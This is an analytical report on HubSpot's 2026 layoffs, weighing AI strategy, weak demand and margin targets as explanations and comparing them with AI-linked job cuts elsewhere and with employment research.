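Finance chief Kate Bueker said on the November earnings call that HubSpot was reinvesting savings from the October reorganisation, according to Byerly's account. This is the best evidence that HubSpot wanted to shift its spending and not only to raise its profit.

Some of the money may go to specialists. Byerly reports that HubSpot is adding solution consultants, who help customers set up and use the software, and more support from partners, so that more of its larger customers go from trying agents to paying for them. For smaller customers, it is relying on simpler setup and pricing. A company making this change could need more people who can connect an agent to a large customer's records and fewer who sell basic plans to small firms.

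A company moving money into AI products would normally spend more on developing them, but HubSpot's research and development costs fell by 5% in the second quarter. That was before the layoffs, so the drop doesn't show what happened to the savings. If HubSpot is now putting the savings into products, its research and development costs should start rising again in 2027.

HubSpot also had enough cash to keep everyone and hire the specialists, if it had bought back fewer of its own shares.

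The accounting helps explain why it didn't. Salaries reduce the operating margin, but share buybacks do not. Once HubSpot had promised a higher margin for 2027, it had to fund any new AI specialist through faster sales growth or cuts to other costs, even though it wasn't short of cash.

### How much could the cuts save?

Suppose each of the 660 roles costs HubSpot between $150,000 and $200,000 a year in pay, benefits and payroll taxes, excluding stock. The cuts would save $99 million to $132 million a year. In August HubSpot expected 2026 revenue of about $3.68 billion, so the savings would equal 2.7% to 3.6% of revenue.

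That is close to the gain of two to three percentage points promised for 2027, and slightly above it. How much of the gain the cuts can deliver depends on how much HubSpot reinvests:

| Share of savings reinvested | Yearly savings left | As a share of 2026 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | $99 million to $132 million | 2.7% to 3.6% |
| A quarter | $74 million to $99 million | 2.0% to 2.7% |
| Half | $50 million to $66 million | 1.3% to 1.8% |
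| Three quarters | $25 million to $33 million | 0.7% to 0.9% |

If HubSpot reinvests half, the cuts alone won't meet even the lower end of its promise. It would have to make up the rest by hiring slowly, as it did earlier in 2026, or by saving elsewhere.

The table also slightly overstates the savings as a share of revenue in 2027, because some employees will stay on the payroll until March and revenue will be higher. If revenue grows by 12%, the full savings would be between 2.4% and 3.2% of it.

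The estimated savings match what HubSpot promised, which suggests that it may have chosen the number of cuts with that target in mind. This is only weak evidence, because the estimate relies on assumed salaries. If many of the jobs are outside the United States, where pay is often lower, the savings could be well under $99 million.

### Is HubSpot cutting salaries to pay its AI bills?

As Bueker said in August, AI costs "partially offset" what HubSpot was saving on headcount. Byerly reports the same pattern for the third quarter.

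HubSpot's free trials and lower prices probably made these costs harder to cover, especially as customers used the agents more. Rangan said in August that the agents' monthly actions had more than tripled since the start of the year. Even if the cost of each action fell, the total bill could easily have grown faster than the income from credits.

On the assumptions above, if HubSpot's AI costs rose by one percentage point of its 2026 revenue, or about $37 million, the company would have to cut between about 185 and 245 jobs to offset the increase. Cutting all 660 would offset a rise of roughly three points.

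However, "partially offset" means that HubSpot was already saving more on headcount than it was adding in AI costs. In both quarters, its margin was three points higher than a year earlier. If higher AI costs lowered the margin by one point, for example, slower hiring and other savings must have raised it by four. The margin rose before HubSpot laid anyone off, so its AI bills up to September did not force it to cut jobs.

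Future AI costs could have been a bigger worry, because HubSpot wants many more customers to use agents, which would add to its computing bill. If the board expected those costs to keep rising but had promised a higher margin, it would have had good reason to look for savings elsewhere.

This explanation is hard to tell apart from a shift of money to AI products. When HubSpot pays for the computing behind a free trial, the expense is both an AI bill and an investment in a future customer. The clearest difference would be in HubSpot's workforce, which should recover if the savings pay for engineers and consultants but may stay smaller if they pay for computing.

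### Has AI weakened demand for HubSpot?

The timing fits this explanation well. The board approved the cuts the day after the end of a quarter in which HubSpot gained about half as many customers as in the first quarter. Customer growth was still weakening a month later, when Bueker said she expected fewer than 5,000 net new customers in the fourth quarter, according to Byerly.

HubSpot may therefore have hired for growth that didn't arrive. Its workforce grew in 2026 while customer gains were shrinking. For example, if a company staffs its sales and setup teams for 10,000 net new customers a quarter but gains 5,000, it will probably have too many people in those teams, even if AI does none of their work and total revenue is still rising.

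HubSpot's executives blamed AI for part of the slowdown, which is plausible, but they had a reason to prefer this explanation. An industry-wide shift in technology makes a slowdown look less like management's fault than weak products or bad pricing would. It also makes the slowdown look more temporary, because customers may get used to the new technology.

HubSpot's own trials and price cuts also contributed, and small firms can become more careful about prices for reasons unrelated to AI. So weaker demand was very likely a cause of the job cuts, but it is much less certain how much AI contributed to that weaker demand.

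Rangan's denial is no obstacle here, because it covered only efficiencies.

### Was it ordinary cost-cutting?

HubSpot's layoffs don't fit the most familiar kind of AI washing, in which a company claims that AI has replaced its workers. Companies that engage in AI washing usually want credit for being efficient. Rangan declined that credit, even though HubSpot sells agents meant to save labour and could have used its own layoffs to advertise them.

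HubSpot may have wanted lower costs and then described the cuts in terms of a strategy it already had. A company can adopt the flatter structure that Puri reports, or raise its margin, without AI. The fall in the share price gave management another reason to show investors that it could control costs. Dina reports that Brian Halligan later complained that HubSpot may have focused too much on short-term financial targets. His complaint is consistent with this explanation, though he was not talking about the layoffs.

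The layoff of January 2023 shows what HubSpot did in a slowdown before it had AI agents:

| | January 2023 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs cut | about 500 | about 660 |
| Share of workforce | 7% | 7% |
| Main reasons HubSpot gave | Growth slowed faster than expected after the pandemic | New AI strategy and a flatter structure |
| AI agents on sale | None | Several |

Rangan told staff in 2023 that customers were dealing with inflation, tighter budgets and longer decisions. Tighter budgets and longer decisions were also among HubSpot's main complaints in 2026. The company had therefore responded to similar sales problems in 2023 with a cut of the same proportion, without using AI to explain it.

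HubSpot also had a layoff in January 2023, the month of Rangan's first pivot to AI, but blamed it on slower growth. The shared timing of the new strategy and the job cuts in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that one caused the other.

The 2023 layoff is only a limited guide to the one in 2026. HubSpot was more profitable in 2026, and its revenue was still growing by 17% in the third quarter. The earlier layoff shows that HubSpot could cut 7% of its staff without AI, but the two cuts could have had different causes, so it doesn't show that AI made no difference in 2026.

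HubSpot's workforce recovered quickly after the first layoff, reaching 8,246 employees by the end of 2024, about 850 more than before it. A similar recovery by 2028 would make it hard to argue that AI had permanently replaced the 660 workers. It could mean that the cuts were a temporary response to weak sales, or that HubSpot was hiring for new AI roles, so the kinds of jobs it fills will matter as much as the total.

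### Which explanations fit best?

Weak demand and the margin promise together best explain why HubSpot acted in October, why it chose a layoff over a slower hiring freeze, and why it wanted to save on salaries despite having $1.3 billion in cash and investments. Given Bueker's statement about reinvestment, AI spending probably also mattered, at least in deciding where some of the savings would go.

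The least convincing main explanation for the cuts is that AI already does the work of the 660 employees. Efficiency gains from AI may still have made the decision easier, especially if smaller teams needed fewer managers. Rangan's denial doesn't rule this out, and the August call makes it hard to believe that these gains played no part.

The evidence doesn't show whether the AI strategy was a reason for the cuts or mostly a way of describing them. HubSpot had weak sales, a margin to raise and a new AI strategy to pay for at the same time, and any of the three could have led it to cut jobs. The best test would be whether it would still have cut 660 jobs if customer growth had held up. If so, the strategy was more of a cause. The January 2023 layoff suggests that slow sales could have led to a cut of this size without any AI strategy.

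## How do the cuts compare with other AI-linked layoffs in software?

HubSpot gave an unusual explanation for its job cuts. Salesforce, Block and Snap all said AI let them work with fewer people, the explanation Yamini Rangan rejected. US employers blamed AI for about a fifth of the job cuts they announced in the first 11 months of 2026. Studies of employment show less disruption than that figure suggests, and the clearest effect so far is slower hiring of young workers.

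### Four other companies

| Company and date | Jobs | Share of staff | Reason management gave | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce, September 2025 | 4,000 in support | about 5% | AI agents handle half of customer conversations | Unclear |
| Block, February 2026 | over 4,000 | about 40% | Smaller teams with AI tools can do more | Up more than 20% |
| Atlassian, March 2026 | about 1,600 | 10% | To pay for AI and for sales to large companies | Up slightly |
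| Snap, April 2026 | about 1,000 | 16% | AI lets small teams work faster | Up |
| Salesforce, August 2026 | 133 | under 0.2% | None in its state filings | Unclear |
| HubSpot, October 2026 | about 660 | 7% | New AI strategy and flatter structure, not AI efficiencies | Down about 9% in five weeks |
| Block, November 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Better tools for routine tasks, changed responsibilities | Unclear |

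The share prices are at best a rough guide to how investors reacted to the cuts. Salesforce's chief executive disclosed the 2025 cuts in a podcast, so investors had no formal announcement to react to. Block's November cuts came a day after its quarterly results, and HubSpot published weak forecasts during the five weeks the table covers.

**Salesforce** is the most useful comparison because it is HubSpot's much larger rival in CRM software and sells similar AI agents. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said he had cut customer support from 9,000 people to about 5,000 "because I need less heads" (McCann, 2025, *AI Agents Slash 4,000 Salesforce Jobs*). The cut amounted to 44% of the support staff, but only about 5% of the company's 76,453 employees.

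Benioff also said that AI was handling about half of all customer conversations, according to Computing's *Salesforce confirms 4,000 job cuts as AI takes over customer support*. That is roughly consistent with cutting the team from 9,000 to 5,000. If the remaining conversations took as much work as before, Salesforce would need 4,500 people. They are probably harder, which could explain why it kept 5,000.

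The match isn't proof, though, because AI can handle half of all conversations without halving the work that people do. A chatbot on a help page also attracts questions that customers would once have looked up themselves.

Not all of the 4,000 jobs ended in dismissal either. Salesforce says it moved hundreds of support engineers into faster-growing parts of the business and chose not to replace some of the people who left other roles. One support engineer moved to contract renewals, where she could fix the technical problems that made customers want to leave. Salesforce sells the agents involved, so it has an interest in describing the change favorably. But its account fits what Benioff told Fortune (2025) a few weeks before the podcast. He said Salesforce would hire no more software engineers, customer service agents or lawyers, but was still hiring salespeople and staff to help customers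 adopt AI.

A year later the link to AI was much weaker. Salesforce told officials in Washington state and California that it would cut 133 jobs from 5 October, the day before HubSpot's announcement (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round*). The 59 jobs in Washington were mostly in engineering and included a senior vice president. Salesforce did not mention AI in the filings, although Benioff had spent the past year crediting AI tools with making the company more efficient.

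On 26 February 2026, Jack Dorsey, co-founder and chief executive of Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, announced that it would shrink from more than 10,000 employees to just under 6,000. He made the boldest claim for AI, telling shareholders in a letter that a much smaller team using Block's own AI tools could "do more and do it better" (quoted in Kurtenbach, 2026, *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block*). Like HubSpot, Block wanted a flatter structure, but Fortune (2026) reports that Dorsey tied the layoffs directly to efficiency gains from AI.

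Investors responded well to Block's job cuts. Its shares were up 22% in after-hours trading when Reuters' *Jack Dorsey’s Block to cut over 4,000 jobs as AI use expands* (2026) came out, and they later went from $54.53 to nearly $69, a rise of about 26%. Some of the rise may have been a response to Block's results, released at the same time, which showed gross profit up 24%.

In August, Dorsey said AI was helping Block develop and release products faster with nearly half its staff gone, and that other businesses could copy the approach (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). In November, the company cut jobs again. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, which draws on messages Business Insider had seen, says the cuts affected customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content. Block told those employees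 it was using better tools for routine tasks, but did not specifically mention AI. In February, Dorsey had argued for one large cut, saying that repeated rounds destroy morale and trust.

Block expects its February cuts to save $800 million to $900 million a year, or roughly $200,000 to $225,000 per job. If HubSpot's jobs cost as much, cutting 660 of them would save $132 million to $149 million a year, which is at or above the top of the range estimated from assumed salaries.

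CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) lists **Atlassian** and **Snap** among the technology companies that have announced large cuts because of AI. Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, gave a reason similar to Block's. It said AI reduced repetitive work, so small teams could move faster.

Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, made cuts much more like HubSpot's. Its chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, said the company was cutting jobs to fund investment in AI and in sales to large companies. He told staff that replacing people with AI was not Atlassian's approach, but that it would be disingenuous to pretend AI didn't change the skills the company needed or the number of jobs in some areas.

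### Where HubSpot is unusual

Salesforce in 2025, Block in February and Snap all explained their cuts by saying that AI now does the work. Atlassian said it was moving money and roles to AI products. HubSpot most resembles Atlassian, because Rangan tied the cuts to what HubSpot wanted to sell and finance chief Kate Bueker later said it was reinvesting some of the savings. The Salesforce cuts of August 2026 have no stated explanation. Block's explanation of its latest cuts sounds like automation, but the company didn't use the word AI.

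HubSpot went further than Atlassian in denying that AI was replacing people. Cannon-Brookes denied it but then conceded that AI did reduce the need for some jobs. Rangan made no such concession, even though she had told investors two months earlier that HubSpot was doing more with less.

Rangan did not attribute the cuts to efficiency gains from AI, which looks odd commercially. Benioff's layoffs had also advertised Salesforce's agents, and judging by Block's share price, investors would reward a chief executive who credited AI. But HubSpot's customers are mostly small businesses, whose owners may not want to hear that their supplier has replaced its staff with software. Claiming efficiency gains would also have invited questions about which work AI had taken over.

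HubSpot may also have had less basis for claiming that AI could do the work of the people it cut. Salesforce had a single large department whose work its AI agents could take on, and it could count the conversations they handled. HubSpot's cuts fell partly on managers, so it had no similar number to report.

Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, described a wider change in how technology companies organise themselves, saying they were heading into "a new frontier" and that AI agents could start to appear on organisation charts (Rogelberg, 2026). The article's title, *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending*, suggests a motive that companies seldom give in layoff letters. A company that has spent heavily on AI needs to show a return, and a smaller payroll is the easiest return to measure. On this account, AI spending leads to the layoffs whether or not the tools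 have made anyone more productive.

### How many job cuts do employers blame on AI?

The best-known count of AI-linked layoffs comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off employees find new work. It adds up the job cuts US-based employers announce each month and sorts them by the reason the employer gives.

*Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) counts 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, up 71% from October and the most for any November since 2022. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of these cuts, or 28%, according to CFi.CN. Market and economic conditions accounted for another 33%.

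| January to November | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All announced cuts | 1,170,821 | 692,510 |
| Cuts blamed on AI | about 55,000 | 142,393 |
| AI's share | about 5% | 21% |

The 2025 figures for AI are calculated from the 160% increase that CFi.CN gives. AI's share of total cuts roughly quadrupled, partly because cuts for other reasons fell by half. Government agencies had announced around 300,000 cuts by this point in 2025, but only 23,794 in 2026. If cuts for other reasons had stayed at their 2025 level, AI's share in 2026 would have been about 11%.

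Technology companies announced 178,450 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, more than any other industry and 16% more than a year earlier, even though layoffs fell overall. In November, however, technology accounted for only 6,949 cuts, and Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said consumer products makers and insurers were now citing AI too. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes him as saying these companies were tying AI to long-term plans for how work gets done.

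The monthly numbers depend heavily on a few big announcements. November's AI figure was more than 16 times October's, so employers blamed AI for no more than about 1,300 cuts in October. In November, Procter & Gamble, the maker of Tide and Pampers, said it would cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply workforce by 2030. This plan probably accounted for most of November's AI cuts, because the company is based in Ohio, which had the most cuts of any state that month, and consumer products had its highest monthly total since at least 2012. Many of those jobs will not disappear for years.

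HubSpot's 660 cuts, announced in October, could reasonably be counted under AI, restructuring or economic conditions, depending on which sentence of the company's explanation the counter relies on. If all 660 were counted under AI, they would make up about half of that month's AI total. Fewer would qualify, because the count covers only the United States and HubSpot's cuts are worldwide.

Challenger records what employers say, so it can't correct for an employer that exaggerates AI's role or keeps quiet about it. Block's November cuts could easily be missing from the AI column, because the company spoke only of "better tools". A company can also blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports a sensible test from Challenger and the labour data firm Lightcast, that a company's plan has to specify the work AI changes. Benioff's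 claim about support conversations meets this test, but Dorsey's claim in February that AI had changed what it means to run a company mostly doesn't.

Even taken at face value, the AI cuts are only about 1% of US layoffs and dismissals. They averaged about 13,000 a month in 2026, while US employers typically lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people a month. The true share could be higher, because most layoffs never make the news and some of those may also involve AI.

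The wider job market was weak in November but showed no wave of layoffs. Employers cut a net 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Economists at Goldman Sachs call this a "low-hire, low-fire" market. They expect it to last through 2027 and AI to displace more workers after that, according to Cameron's *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*.

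### What employers tell state governments

Since March 2025, New York's layoff notice form has included a box for employers to tick if "technological innovation or automation" is a reason for the cuts. Employers that tick it must name the technology. By early 2026, about 160 companies had filed notices, and none had ticked the box.

A chief executive can gain from telling shareholders that AI has made the company leaner, but ticking a box on a government form to attribute layoffs to AI brings only bad publicity. The blank boxes may mean that AI caused few layoffs, or that companies saw no benefit in admitting its role.

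The wording is also open to interpretation. HubSpot could leave the box blank based on Rangan's denial, even if AI had hurt its sales or it wanted to spend the savings on AI products. Atlassian could argue that moving money from one team to another isn't automation.

Other states' forms are even less informative about AI. Salesforce said in its Washington notice that its cuts did not result from relocation or contracting out. Washington law requires employers to address those two points but not automation, so the lack of any mention of AI is little evidence of whether it played a role.

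### What studies of employment show

Researchers can use employment data instead of relying on company statements. They usually rank occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then check whether employment has fallen in jobs near the top, such as programming and customer service, compared with jobs near the bottom, such as nursing aide.

The most widely discussed study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University. It used monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. It found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Employment of software developers in that age group was down nearly 20% from its peak. Employment of older workers in the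 same occupations held steady or grew.

The 13% figure comes from comparing workers within the same company in the same month. If a bank freezes all hiring because interest rates have gone up, it should end up with fewer young programmers and fewer young cashiers, and the comparison cancels that out. It can't cancel out causes that affect programmers but not cashiers. Technology companies hired far too many programmers during the pandemic, and a company correcting that mistake would cut programmers and not cashiers, with or without AI. The Stanford team got similar results after leaving out technology companies, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it, because banks and retailers also hired a lot of programmers in those years.

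*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), by Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum of Harvard University, looked at companies instead of occupations. It used résumés and job advertisements covering 62 million workers at 285,000 US companies. A company counted as an AI adopter if it had advertised for people to build AI into its operations. Over six quarters, junior employment at adopters fell roughly 8% compared with other companies, while senior employment kept growing.

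The fall came mainly from slower hiring, not dismissals. Layoff figures would therefore miss most of it, because a job that a company never advertises doesn't appear in Challenger's count or on a state form. The pattern also resembles HubSpot's before October, when revenue was growing much faster than staff. The study's main weakness is that adopters differ from other companies, and a business that hired AI specialists in 2023 may already have been planning to employ fewer juniors.

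A more recent study, *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at the AI company Anthropic, combined records of how people use its chatbot, Claude, with the US government's monthly household survey. They did find that people aged 22 to 25 had become about 14% less likely to start a job in the most exposed occupations, though the result was only just statistically significant.

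Anthropic's finding on young workers is in the same direction as Stanford's, which eases the concern that Anthropic may want a reassuring answer because it sells AI. A more serious objection is that a graduate who fails to find a programming job and goes back to university doesn't count as unemployed. All of these studies also describe a period when AI agents were less capable than they were by late 2026, so they are better evidence about the past few years than about what a software company could do with fewer people now.

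If AI is having a large effect on jobs, it should appear early in call centres, because they do the work that Salesforce's and HubSpot's AI support agents are meant to do. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported that worldwide call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, which followed more than ten years of growth. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who left found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

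Offshoring could explain a fall that starts in rich countries, but it can't alone explain a global decline, because moving a job from Ohio to Manila doesn't change the world total. The timing is still weak evidence that AI is the cause, since better websites and ordinary phone menus also reduce calls. The Philippine industry association says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025, though its figure includes other kinds of outsourced office work.

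Benioff said he had cut Salesforce's support staff by 44%, while call centres as a whole lost about 5% of theirs in almost three years. Either Salesforce was far ahead of its customers in using AI, or AI was not the only reason its support staff shrank.

### The dispute over AI washing

Block's layoffs made AI washing a subject of public debate. Bloomberg's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) describes both a fear of rapid job losses and a suspicion that companies were using that fear to disguise ordinary cost-cutting.

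Block's own history gives the sceptics a good case. The company had about 13,000 employees in late 2023, when Dorsey admitted that its staff growth had "far outpaced" the growth of its business. It cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 more in March 2025, as Baller Alert recounts. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) adds that Block's share price had lagged during this restructuring. By February 2026, Block had been shrinking for two years for reasons that Dorsey had explained without mentioning AI.

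Executives also describe AI's effects more modestly when they aren't talking to their own shareholders. Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). Most of their companies used AI, but nearly nine in ten executives said it had not changed employment at their company over the previous three years. Executives gain little by exaggerating to researchers, so these answers are more believable than a shareholder letter. But the survey describes the average company, and a few large employers could cut thousands of jobs without changing the result.

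The other side can point out that Block kept growing. Its gross profit for the third quarter of 2026 was 22% higher than a year earlier, though it had about 40% fewer employees than at the start of the year. If the 4,000 people it laid off had been doing essential work, and nothing had replaced them, the damage should have begun to show by then.

But that evidence doesn't show whether AI or overstaffing made the cuts possible, since a company with thousands of unnecessary employees could also lose them and carry on. Profit is even weaker evidence, because more lending raises it whether a company has 6,000 employees or 10,000. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes a 92% rise in Block's adjusted operating income almost entirely to lending through Cash App, where new consumer loans grew by 40%.

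Salesforce is the stronger example for those who think AI layoffs are real. Benioff named the department, the number of jobs and the share of conversations that AI had taken over, and the jobs were the kind AI agents should affect first. Salesforce later reported that agents resolved 63% of 2.6 million conversations, with customers about as satisfied as they were with human staff. These are the company's own figures about its product, but they are specific enough for an outsider to check if Salesforce released the data. Block's November cuts, in customer and risk operations, also fit the pattern, and Block didn't attribute them to AI, so it doesn't seem to have been using AI as an excuse.

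Even honest company statements can't settle the dispute, because a single job cut can have several causes. Suppose a company has 100 support employees. Slower sales reduce its tickets by 20%, and an AI agent takes over 20% of the remaining tickets. The company now needs 64 people, so it cuts 36 jobs.

The company would have cut 20 jobs instead of 36 if it had not used the agent, and also 20 if it had used the agent but sales had not fallen. AI therefore accounts for 16 to 20 of the 36 cuts, depending on which cause is counted first. The chief executive could truthfully tell investors that AI had allowed the company to shrink, or tell employees that weak demand had forced it to. To find out how much AI contributed, an outsider would need to know the number of tickets before and after, the share the agent resolved, and whether the company later refilled the jobs.
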